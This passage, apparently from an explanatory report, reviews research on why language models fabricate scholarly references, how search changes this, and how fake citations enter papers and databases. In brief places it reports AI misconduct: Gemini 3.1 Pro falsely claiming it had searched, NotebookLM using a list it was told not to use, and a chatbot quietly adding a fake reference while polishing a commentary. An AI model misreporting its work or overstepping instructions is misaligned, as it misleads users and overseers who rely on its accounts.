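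Some parts of a reference also need more repetition than others. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Accuracy for the other authors and the journal name began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. According to Niimi, this is because people mention titles and first authors in all kinds of text, but give volume numbers almost only in bibliographies. This could also explain why GPT-4o had higher error rates for numbers than for words.

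The accuracy of the year, unlike that of the other details, was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 picks a year when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is the instructions, which called for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four of the faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail are dated 2023.

Longer lists contain a higher proportion of errors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine publicly downloadable models produce about 108,000 computer science references in lists of 5, 10 or 15. One model from the company Mistral got 53% of titles right in lists of five and 34% in lists of 15. Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Chen and colleagues infer that models list the best-remembered papers first and then run out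 of them.

Author lists were the weakest field in this test. In lists of 15, every model got fewer than 14% of them right. Linardon's group found the opposite, but it had excluded references with badly wrong authors, which Chen and colleagues counted. Chen and colleagues also found that citation style made no difference, but their models had to fill in the same five fields whatever the style, so the test does not show whether it matters which field comes first.

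### Three disorders in the GPT-4o experiment

If rare references are the hardest to reproduce, a model should fabricate more of them on little-studied subjects. Linardon and colleagues chose their three disorders to test this. Depression is well known to the public and heavily studied. Binge eating disorder is less well known, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, is less studied still. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's references were fabricated.

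| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

The totals fit the prediction, since depression had by far the lowest fabrication rate. Accuracy among the real references followed the same order, with 64% correct in every detail for depression, 60% for binge eating and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

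The number of papers on a topic probably matters as well as their fame. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen have tested them for binge eating. A model asked for at least 20 sources on digital treatments for binge eating quickly runs out of obvious ones, and nearly half of GPT-4o's references on that topic were fabricated.

Body dysmorphic disorder does not fit this pattern, however. It has even fewer trials of digital treatments, but the review of them, which had only 17 references, had a lower fabrication rate than the general overview. The shorter list may have left less room for fabrication, or the difference may be due to chance, since it is based on 14 fabricated references in total.

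The comparison between disorders is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The statistical test treats the 176 references as independent, but they came from only six answers, and references within an answer influence one another. Linardon and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o's training text contains less about the less familiar disorders. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't have access to the training text either.

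### Recent and seminal papers

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. Ten models answered questions on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Each question had two versions. The one Naser calls "seminal" asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser repeated each question three times and checked the references against three databases.

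By this count, the models hallucinated 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for seminal work. Every model had a higher rate for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This is expected if repetition matters, because older classics have had more time to accumulate mentions, and some recent papers appeared after the models' training text ends. The differences between fields also fit this explanation. The rate was 26.6% in AI, where researchers post much of their work online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which relies more on subscription journals.

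The percentages themselves are too high to use as estimates of invention. Naser's software gave each reference a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. Any reference that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. A reference to Cabanac's preprint that left out the second half of its title would share 9 of 16 words and score only 74, even with the right authors and year.

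Naser had another language model look up samples of the results on the web. Of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real. Of 75 with lower scores, which Naser's software had classed as hallucinated under either threshold, 8 were real. Counting every reference that scored 65 or higher as real reduces the hallucination rate for all 69,557 references from 41.7% to 17.4%. The range across the ten models falls from 11–57% to 9–24%.

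The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than the rates for both versions of the question, probably because it includes answers for which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers to choose from. The gap between requests for recent papers and requests for seminal ones is better evidence than either rate, because it appeared in all ten models. Part of that gap may be an artefact if databases are worse at matching new papers.

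Naser also found that real references recur more often than invented ones. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. When the same model answered a question three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared only once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

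This result supports the idea of memorisation, because different models can reproduce the same text for a well-known paper, whereas an invented reference can take many forms. But if the figures include answers drawn from Naser's candidate lists, some of the agreement came from the lists. Repetition also doesn't guarantee that a reference is real, since models repeat some invented names, such as Aris Thorne.

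Naser's conclusion that asking for references causes the fabrication is weaker than it sounds. Naser bases it on the absence of formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for references. But the instructions for those questions prohibited citing any papers, so the result mainly shows that the models followed the instructions.

The audit covered small and mid-sized models without web search, so its rates do not describe the strongest systems. It allows two comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same family. GPT-5-mini hallucinated less than the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick hallucinated less than the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Both differences remain under the more lenient threshold. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 under both thresholds.

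### Facts that appear only once

The best-known mathematical theory of hallucination also starts from repetition. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers, and *Nature* published the result in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

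The theory concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays are the standard example because no rule connects a person to a date. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday is stated only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates from this that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be about people whose birthday the training text never states.

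A model that imitates the text well will therefore state birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time. It has no way of working them out, so nearly all of them will be wrong. The theorem makes this precise for facts that have no pattern:

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of facts in the training text. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With the numbers above, it is about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 facts, the third term alone would be 0.9, so the bound is useful only for very large collections of facts.

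The theorem doesn't predict made-up references. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages, in their CVs and in several indexes, so few papers would appear only once in the training data. They conclude that there is "no statistical reason" for pretraining to produce fake references, except perhaps for very new publications. The 2026 version repeats the point but acknowledges that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

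Kalai and colleagues instead suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store such information. A database can hold every title exactly, but a model has to use the same internal numbers for titles, grammar, recipes and everything else it has learned. A more general theorem in the same work covers this case. It treats the model as a judge of whether a given text is valid, by checking whether the model's probability for that text exceeds a set level:

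rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of wrong judgements − (number of valid texts ÷ number of false ones) − δ

A model will produce fake references if its probabilities do not separate real references from plausible fakes, whatever the reason. Larger models did better in Naser's audit, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues also found that the larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family got 40% of titles right in lists of 15, while the smaller got 29%.

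The bound based on facts seen once in training may still apply to parts of a reference. A little-cited article's title might appear in ten places, but its page numbers or DOI in only one or two. Kalai and colleagues treat a reference as a single fact and do not test this idea, but it would fit the order in which the fields of a reference became reliable in Niimi's results.

Another objection is to the theory's definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the original version counts as a fact any statement that can occur in the documents from which the training text comes, and has no separate notion of truth. A reference to a real paper that those documents never mention would therefore count as a hallucination, and a fake reference that many authors had copied would count as a fact.

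The theorem also applies only to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Chatbots get further training that could teach them to admit more often when they don't know, so the theory needs a second part to explain why they still guess.

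### Rewards for guessing

Tests also encourage guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of giving the right DOI, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average −1.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

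Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

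This shows that common tests favour guessing, but not that they cause fake references. A direct experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with penalties for wrong answers and one without, and compare their references, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and argues only that they encourage guessing.

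Models also differ widely in how often they make up answers, even when their developers compete on much the same benchmarks. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes with made-up species names and were allowed to answer "NA" for unknown species. The best model gave a false answer for 0.5% of the names and the worst for 92%. Evidently, developers can build a model that declines to answer despite benchmarks that reward guessing.

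For references, the user's request may be just as important. Linardon's group asked for at least 20 sources, so a model that listed fewer would not have met the request. Naser told models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. These instructions would conflict if a model could recall only five papers, because inventing three more would satisfy the first instruction but break the second.

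### Signs of invention in repeated answers

References alone can show which details go wrong together and how accuracy changes with a paper's fame, but not whether the correct record was missing from the model or was there without affecting the output, because both would lead to the same wrong DOI. A resemblance to a real paper also doesn't prove that the model drew on it, since a title made of a field's usual phrases will resemble some real title anyway. Naser found that only 6% of the references classed as hallucinated had no detectable resemblance to a publication on record, which therefore doesn't establish Naser's conclusion that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones.

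A model's answers to further questions can hint that a reference is invented, even when the reference itself gives no sign of it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal and colleagues had models produce titles, then asked them several times, in separate sessions, who had written each paper. The answers tended to agree for real papers and vary for invented ones, though the models they tested are now old.

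Three models showed the same effect when Kalai and colleagues asked them for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different years and three different titles, about boosting, algebraic methods and algorithms for playing games. Each title was plausible for a computer scientist, but none was right.

More recent models still show the pattern. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 30% to 20% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 37% to 34% for Claude. These were general questions, not requests for references, but the results show that many of these models' wrong answers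 change from one attempt to the next.

### Evidence from inside models

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity differs for right and wrong references. They fed finished references to the larger Qwen2.5 model and recorded its activity as it processed each field. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from this activity whether the field was correct.

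Given one wrong field and one correct field of the same kind, the probes ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on one field was almost useless on the others, scoring between 46% and 59%. The model therefore seems to have no single internal signal for a fake reference, which fits the many references in which some fields are right and others wrong.

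But the probes may have detected something simpler than knowledge of the truth. Qwen2.5 processes text in 64 layers, and the probes were already fairly accurate at the second, where the model has done little with the text. They could have learned that certain famous names or common title words tend to appear in correct references. The model was also reading complete references, so the experiment does not show that a warning signal existed before the model wrote them.

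Chen and colleagues next looked for individual neurons, the small units whose activity the model combines, that were more active when a field was wrong. They found between 30 and 224 for each field, out of nearly 1.8 million. To test whether these neurons caused errors, they turned them off while the model wrote new references. The share of correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8% with the title neurons off, and the share of correct author lists rose from 17.5% to 23.7% with the author neurons off.

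This is modest evidence of a cause. Each condition involved about 100 references, so the gain is only six or seven more correct titles. Years and journals became slightly less accurate when their own neurons were off, and the accuracy of DOIs hardly changed. Making the title neurons four times as active reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also left no correct author lists and almost no correct DOIs, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles.

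*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, examines one false attribution in more detail. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, the model declined to name a paper.

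The researchers had built a simplified stand-in for the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable things such as a name or a topic. One group of features, active by default, made the model more likely to decline to answer. Features for familiar names suppressed this group. The researchers tested this with an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model normally declined to say which sport Batkin played, but when the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess.

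Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, even though the model did not recall a paper he had written. It then gave a paper from the right field. The same mechanism could explain why fake references so often carry the names of real specialists, since a prominent name makes the model more likely to answer but doesn't make the details more accurate. It would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the identifiable authors on hallucinated references are unusually prominent.

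However, the analysis covers one older model and a handful of questions. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has traced the Schleider reference or any of the published fakes in this way, and most couldn't be traced because the prompt and the exact model are unknown.

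## What changes with newer models and with search

Models that write references from memory have improved since 2023, but they still make some up. Search helps more, because it lets the model read a record of the paper before writing the reference. In tests from the second half of 2026, the leading research tools almost never invented a paper. They more often got details wrong or missed relevant work.

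### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5

The usual baseline is an April 2023 experiment reported in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 subjects, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error. This left about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's that were both real and free of substantive errors.

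Most of the improvement came from journal articles, where the fabricated share fell from 73% to 18%. For book chapters, the share was 70% with both models, although the two sets of papers cited only 33 chapters in total.

Later percentages do not continue this trend. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, but it fabricated 20% of its references in Linardon and colleagues' experiment. Both groups counted a work as real if its title and authors roughly matched, so the lack of progress probably comes from their different tasks. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources on subjects suited to first-year student essays, while Linardon's group asked for at least 20 on a particular mental disorder. The definition matters more in other studies. In Naser's, a looser one cut the fabrication rate for models without search from 42% to 17%.

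For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz's group removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Overall, 55% of the answers named a paper that the researchers could not find. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35%. That is still nearly twice GPT-4's rate in 2023, probably because the models had to find a paper for one specific passage and could not just list the best-known works on a subject.

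Naming a real paper was also easier than describing it correctly. GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76% of its answers, but got all the details right in only 48%. Most of the errors were in the author lists. Across all 26 models, when the paper was real and its identifier worked, the journal was right 97% of the time and the author list 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the others.

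Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but it declined to supply a reference in 52% of its answers. Of the references it supplied, 21% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13%. A model can therefore have a low fabrication rate partly because it often declines, not only because it supplies accurate references.

Even with the same model, the accuracy of references depends on the settings. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compares about 20,000 references at each of two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model does before it answers. The share with correct details rose from 61% at the lower level to 72% at the higher level.

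### How a model with search writes a reference

A model with search still writes one token at a time, but it starts by writing a search query. The search tool returns web pages, and the software adds text from them to the prompt. If that text includes the cited paper's volume and page numbers, the model is much more likely to write them correctly.

Models rarely invent references when they are given the records to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models chose references from a set of papers shown to them. The share of citations that matched none of those papers was at most 1.2% for any model and zero for five, including GPT-5.

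However, nothing forces a model to copy a record exactly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes an experiment by Stefan Szeider, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for references to 104 computer science papers. With web search, 28% were perfect. When the software exported records directly from a database, 83% were perfect. When the model read the database records and wrote the references itself, it left out the DOI, volume and page numbers 37% of the time, although it could have copied them.

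The search can also find the wrong record. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who ran the BibTeX study, asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper called "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy". GPT-5 returned a different paper with the same first author, year and disease. The journal, volume and pages all belonged together, so a reader couldn't spot the mistake from the reference alone.

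If the retrieved page lacks a detail, the model may fill it in from memory. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right title, authors, year and conference for a well-known paper on social networks, but put it on pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. Rao and Callison-Burch classify the page numbers as fabricated. But both numbers are too low by nine, the paper's length in pages, so they could also come from another version of the proceedings in which one paper had moved. Search services don't show whether a model copied a detail from a page or filled it in from memory.

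Checking only that a cited paper exists will miss references that are irrelevant or don't support the claim. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, mention a study in which about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. *BizSage* (2026), a paper about a research system for business studies, reports that 20 literature surveys by another system, InternAgent-1.5, contained only five invented references, but about 40% of the real references came from unrelated fields.

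### A test with 931 known papers

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, on 931 real papers. They gave the models each paper's title and first author and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a standard file format for bibliographies that lists a work's details in labelled fields. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and fell into three groups: highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and papers from 2025 and 2026.

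Every request was for a real paper, so the test measures how well the models fill in the details, not how often they invent a paper when a user asks for sources on a subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models combined.

| Detail | All papers | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
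| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| All details, including type of publication | 83.6 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. The high score for first authors means little because the prompt supplied the name. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers required every author's surname to match. The prompt also supplied the title, and most of the title errors were small differences in form.

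Most errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. The other errors were details that were partly right or came from another paper or version.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the weak results for recent papers that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. This probably explains part of the weakness, since GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, nearly all for highly cited papers, and still got 85% of the details right. But new papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5's training knowledge ends in October 2024, so it should not have memorized any papers from 2025 or 2026. Its accuracy on AI papers still fell from 60% for those from 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, which suggests that search engines did not yet cover the newest ones well.

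The quality of the search seems to matter too. All three models searched for almost every recent paper, but Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of the details right, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude.

### Errors that occur together

Some errors in the BibTeX entries were good predictors of others. When the author was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong 77% of the time, and when the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. A wrong title was a weaker predictor, since the author was wrong in only 33% of those cases.

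Rao and Callison-Burch take the first pattern as a sign that the model had retrieved a different paper. But only 14 of the 1,372 entries with errors had three or more details from another paper or version, while 895 had just one or two errors of any kind. Missing details count as errors, so entries that a model left mostly blank may account for much of the pattern.

As a remedy, the researchers built clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from a service run by Zotero, a free reference manager, or from Crossref. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while searching. The share of correct details rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the details they had previously got right. In a second version, software fetched the record first and the model then used it to correct its earlier entry. Across all three models, this raised the share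 of correct details from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while introducing errors into only 0.8% of the previously correct details.

In the second version, the software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the researchers' own data, an advantage ordinary users don't have. The models in the first version had to find these themselves. The result therefore shows how well references can be corrected once the right record is found, but not how reliably a user will find it.

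It also did little for entries that described the wrong paper, fully correcting only 2 of the 14. The instructions probably contributed, because they told the model to keep its own entry if the two titles didn't match.

### Research tools in 2026

Bienz and colleagues tried informally to make ChatGPT 5 invent a reference. It consistently added extra words, named wrong authors and gave invalid DOIs, but it never produced a wholly invented reference. They did not report how many times they tried. They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve.

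Larger tests have examined "deep research" modes, in which a model plans and runs many searches before writing a report. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, 2026) compared one such mode with ordinary chatbots with search access. They asked for literature on eight research projects and checked the references that human experts had not found. The first three tools in the table date from mid-2025. The researchers tested the fourth in July 2026, on a single project.

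| Tool | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 1 | 149 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 21 | 228 | 57 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 0 | 31 | 108 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

For the three older tools combined, 3% of the references were invented and 64% had errors. The 3% may be too low because Hell and colleagues checked the DOI first and, if it opened any paper, counted the reference as real but with errors. An invented paper with another paper's DOI would therefore be counted as real. In 54 references, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from those of the paper that opened. Some of these may be real papers with a wrong DOI, but if all 54 were invented, the rate would be 12%.

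This problem does not affect ChatGPT Pro 5.5's result, because all 40 of its references were correct. But 40 is a small sample, and a tool that got 7% of its references wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting 40 right in a row.

The number of invented references still varies widely between tools. For *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), Romanov, Bax and Niederer asked seven research tools, five times each, for studies from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, and checked every reference by hand. The tools based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral 3.5 invented no references, and neither did Edison, a specialised literature-search tool. But Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Another 31 of Qwen's references were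 to real papers but contained errors, leaving only two fully correct.

A search function also helps only if the model uses it. In another part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to search when told to, and its responses typically included a false claim that it had searched.

In late July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each in two tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. They asked each tool to find every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The five tools named 120 articles from the researchers' list, counting repeats, and every article they named exists. The prompt required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article, which probably made invented articles less likely. Two of the tools' five reports still gave wrong titles for real articles.

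A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, named one article that does not exist and gave it the DOI of an unrelated paper. The researchers did not score this search, because NotebookLM had used their published list of articles despite being told not to.

The tools missed real articles far more often than they invented fake ones. The most successful tool found 42 of the 102 articles on the list, so a bibliography with no fake references can still leave out most of the relevant literature. Much of the problem was access, as the same tool found 82 when the researchers logged in to their university library.

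Web links are less reliable than these results might suggest. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* covers ten models and research tools, mostly from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of their links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The researchers concluded that those pages had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that nobody archived. Google's deep research tool had the highest rate and OpenAI's had 3.5%, so running more searches doesn't by itself prevent invented links.

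### The newest models

By early December 2026, we had found no test of scholarly references from the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1. The closest evidence comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions about Thai law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of laws, only one of which did not exist. The most accurate version of Gemini 4 invented one of the 3,692 it cited, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited.

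These rates are encouraging, but a nonexistent section is harder to produce by accident than a nonexistent paper. Sections are usually numbered consecutively, so a made-up section number will often match a real section, just as a made-up arXiv number often matches a real paper.

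## How fake references enter papers and databases

Fake references can enter a manuscript when authors ask a chatbot for sources, or when they already have sources and use a chatbot to polish the text, translate it or format the bibliography. A fake can also come from a database that holds a record of it, or from a fabricated paper.

Submitted manuscripts probably contain more fake references than published papers do. Shockman told Naddaf and Quill that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations when publishers trial it on submissions as it does in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

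### Asking a chatbot for sources

An author who asks a chatbot for sources may have no real work in mind. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper arguing that biased algorithms worsen inequality in healthcare. Li and Mei report in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault?", 2026) that its only author, an American high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references before submitting. The journal also found signs of manipulated peer review, which may help explain why the paper was accepted.

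Getting links to sources from chatbots is common. Early in 2026, Bienz and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the tag that ChatGPT adds to web links and found nearly 17,000 articles containing it. The tag suggests that someone got the link from a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the reference is fake, since the link may well open the right page.

### Polishing, translating and formatting

Authors who have real sources can still end up with fake references. This happened to Maxim Topaz, who then started the Lancet audit, according to an interview by Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that chatbots hallucinate, had checked all the references. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that turned out to be fake. The chatbot had added it, and Topaz's checks had missed it.

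Someone who asks an AI tool only to improve a paper's wording has little reason to expect it to add a reference. Comparing the bibliography with the one in the earlier draft would reveal the addition more reliably than reading the finished version.

Translation tools can cause the same problem. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had shown that a translation tool introduced the errors and that the rest of the paper was reliable. In such cases the publisher corrects the paper.

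The clearest case of fake references entering a paper through formatting is a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published it on 29 September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. According to Li and Mei's summary of the retraction notice, the two authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references and did not check the results. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references do not appear in public databases.

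A PubMed ID is a serial number for a record in PubMed. A program that looks up the number can copy the authors, title and journal from the record, as ordinary reference managers do without AI. The number itself contains no information about the article, so a model that doesn't look it up has to match it to one of tens of millions of records from memory. Li and Mei do not report whether Copilot searched for the numbers, but the result suggests that it did not, or that it did not use what it found.

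If the IDs were genuine, each fake replaced a real article that the authors had meant to cite. The authors could recover those articles from their list of IDs, but a reader couldn't identify them from the made-up details alone.

The authors had also used AI to generate the commentary's first figure, which *PNAS* does not allow, so the retraction does not show what the journal would have done about the references alone.

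### Fabricating a whole paper

Some fake references may come from papers that one person or a paper mill fabricated entirely. Naddaf and Quill write that it is unclear how many do.

A fabricated paper can also cite real work. According to Retraction Watch, Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking recent citations of her research on Google Scholar when she found an article that seemed to be a reworded version of her own preprint. Its six listed authors did not exist, but three of them had the same university affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors. Such an article adds to real researchers' citation counts even if every entry in its bibliography is genuine. If somebody cites it, the reference leads to a page with the matching title and authors, as with the fake papers on Zenodo.

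Some journals do little to keep such papers out. After an obstetrics journal sent a mathematics educator an unwanted invitation, the educator replied with a nonsensical manuscript about pregnant women's cravings for prime numbers, written entirely by ChatGPT. The journal published it, according to the educator's account in Retraction Watch.

### How a fake gets a record of its own

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' bibliographies, and labels them as citations. This helps readers find out about old books and reports that are not online. But the same process can give a nonexistent paper an entry:

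1. An author publishes a paper with a fake reference.
2. Google Scholar's software reads the bibliography, finds no matching document and creates an entry from the reference.
3. Another author searches for the subject, finds the entry and copies the reference.
4. Google Scholar counts the new citation, which makes the entry look better established.

Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", supposedly a 2024 conference paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.) The Association for Computational Linguistics published no such paper that year, and the researchers found nothing with a similar title. At least two papers from 2025 cite the supposed paper. The entry alone doesn't show whether one of them caused the entry and the other copied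 it, or both copied an earlier paper.

Databases also spread errors about real works. Semantic Scholar listed a preprint as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", leaving off the last three words, "language generation tasks", and a later paper cited it in that form. Both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar omitted Alex Ray, the first author, from a 2019 OpenAI report on training AI systems to explore safely. Sakai and colleagues write that a wrong arXiv number for the same report has spread to hundreds of citations.

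Authors can import a faulty record with one click using reference managers such as Paperpile, and AI research agents can collect records from the same databases automatically. Sakai and colleagues warn that these agents could make the problem larger and harder to untangle.

The unfinished ResearchGate paper that Bienz and colleagues found is a false record with text that a suspicious reader can open, unlike a Google Scholar entry made from a bibliography. Bienz and colleagues note that ResearchGate lets people create a profile and upload a paper without verification. Here too, the reference may have come before the paper.

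False records also make fakes harder to count. Bienz and colleagues acknowledge that their software would accept a wrong title if the same error appeared in an online database. Zhao and colleagues relied partly on Google Scholar, so their search could also have accepted a fake that enough people had copied.

### Citation errors before chatbots

Bibliographies were unreliable long before ChatGPT, as the one-in-four error rate in medical journals shows. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that the usual faults were misspelled names and errors in the year, journal title or DOI. Authors have also long misreported what cited works say. Citations of nonexistent works were less common, but hundreds of papers cited one such work.

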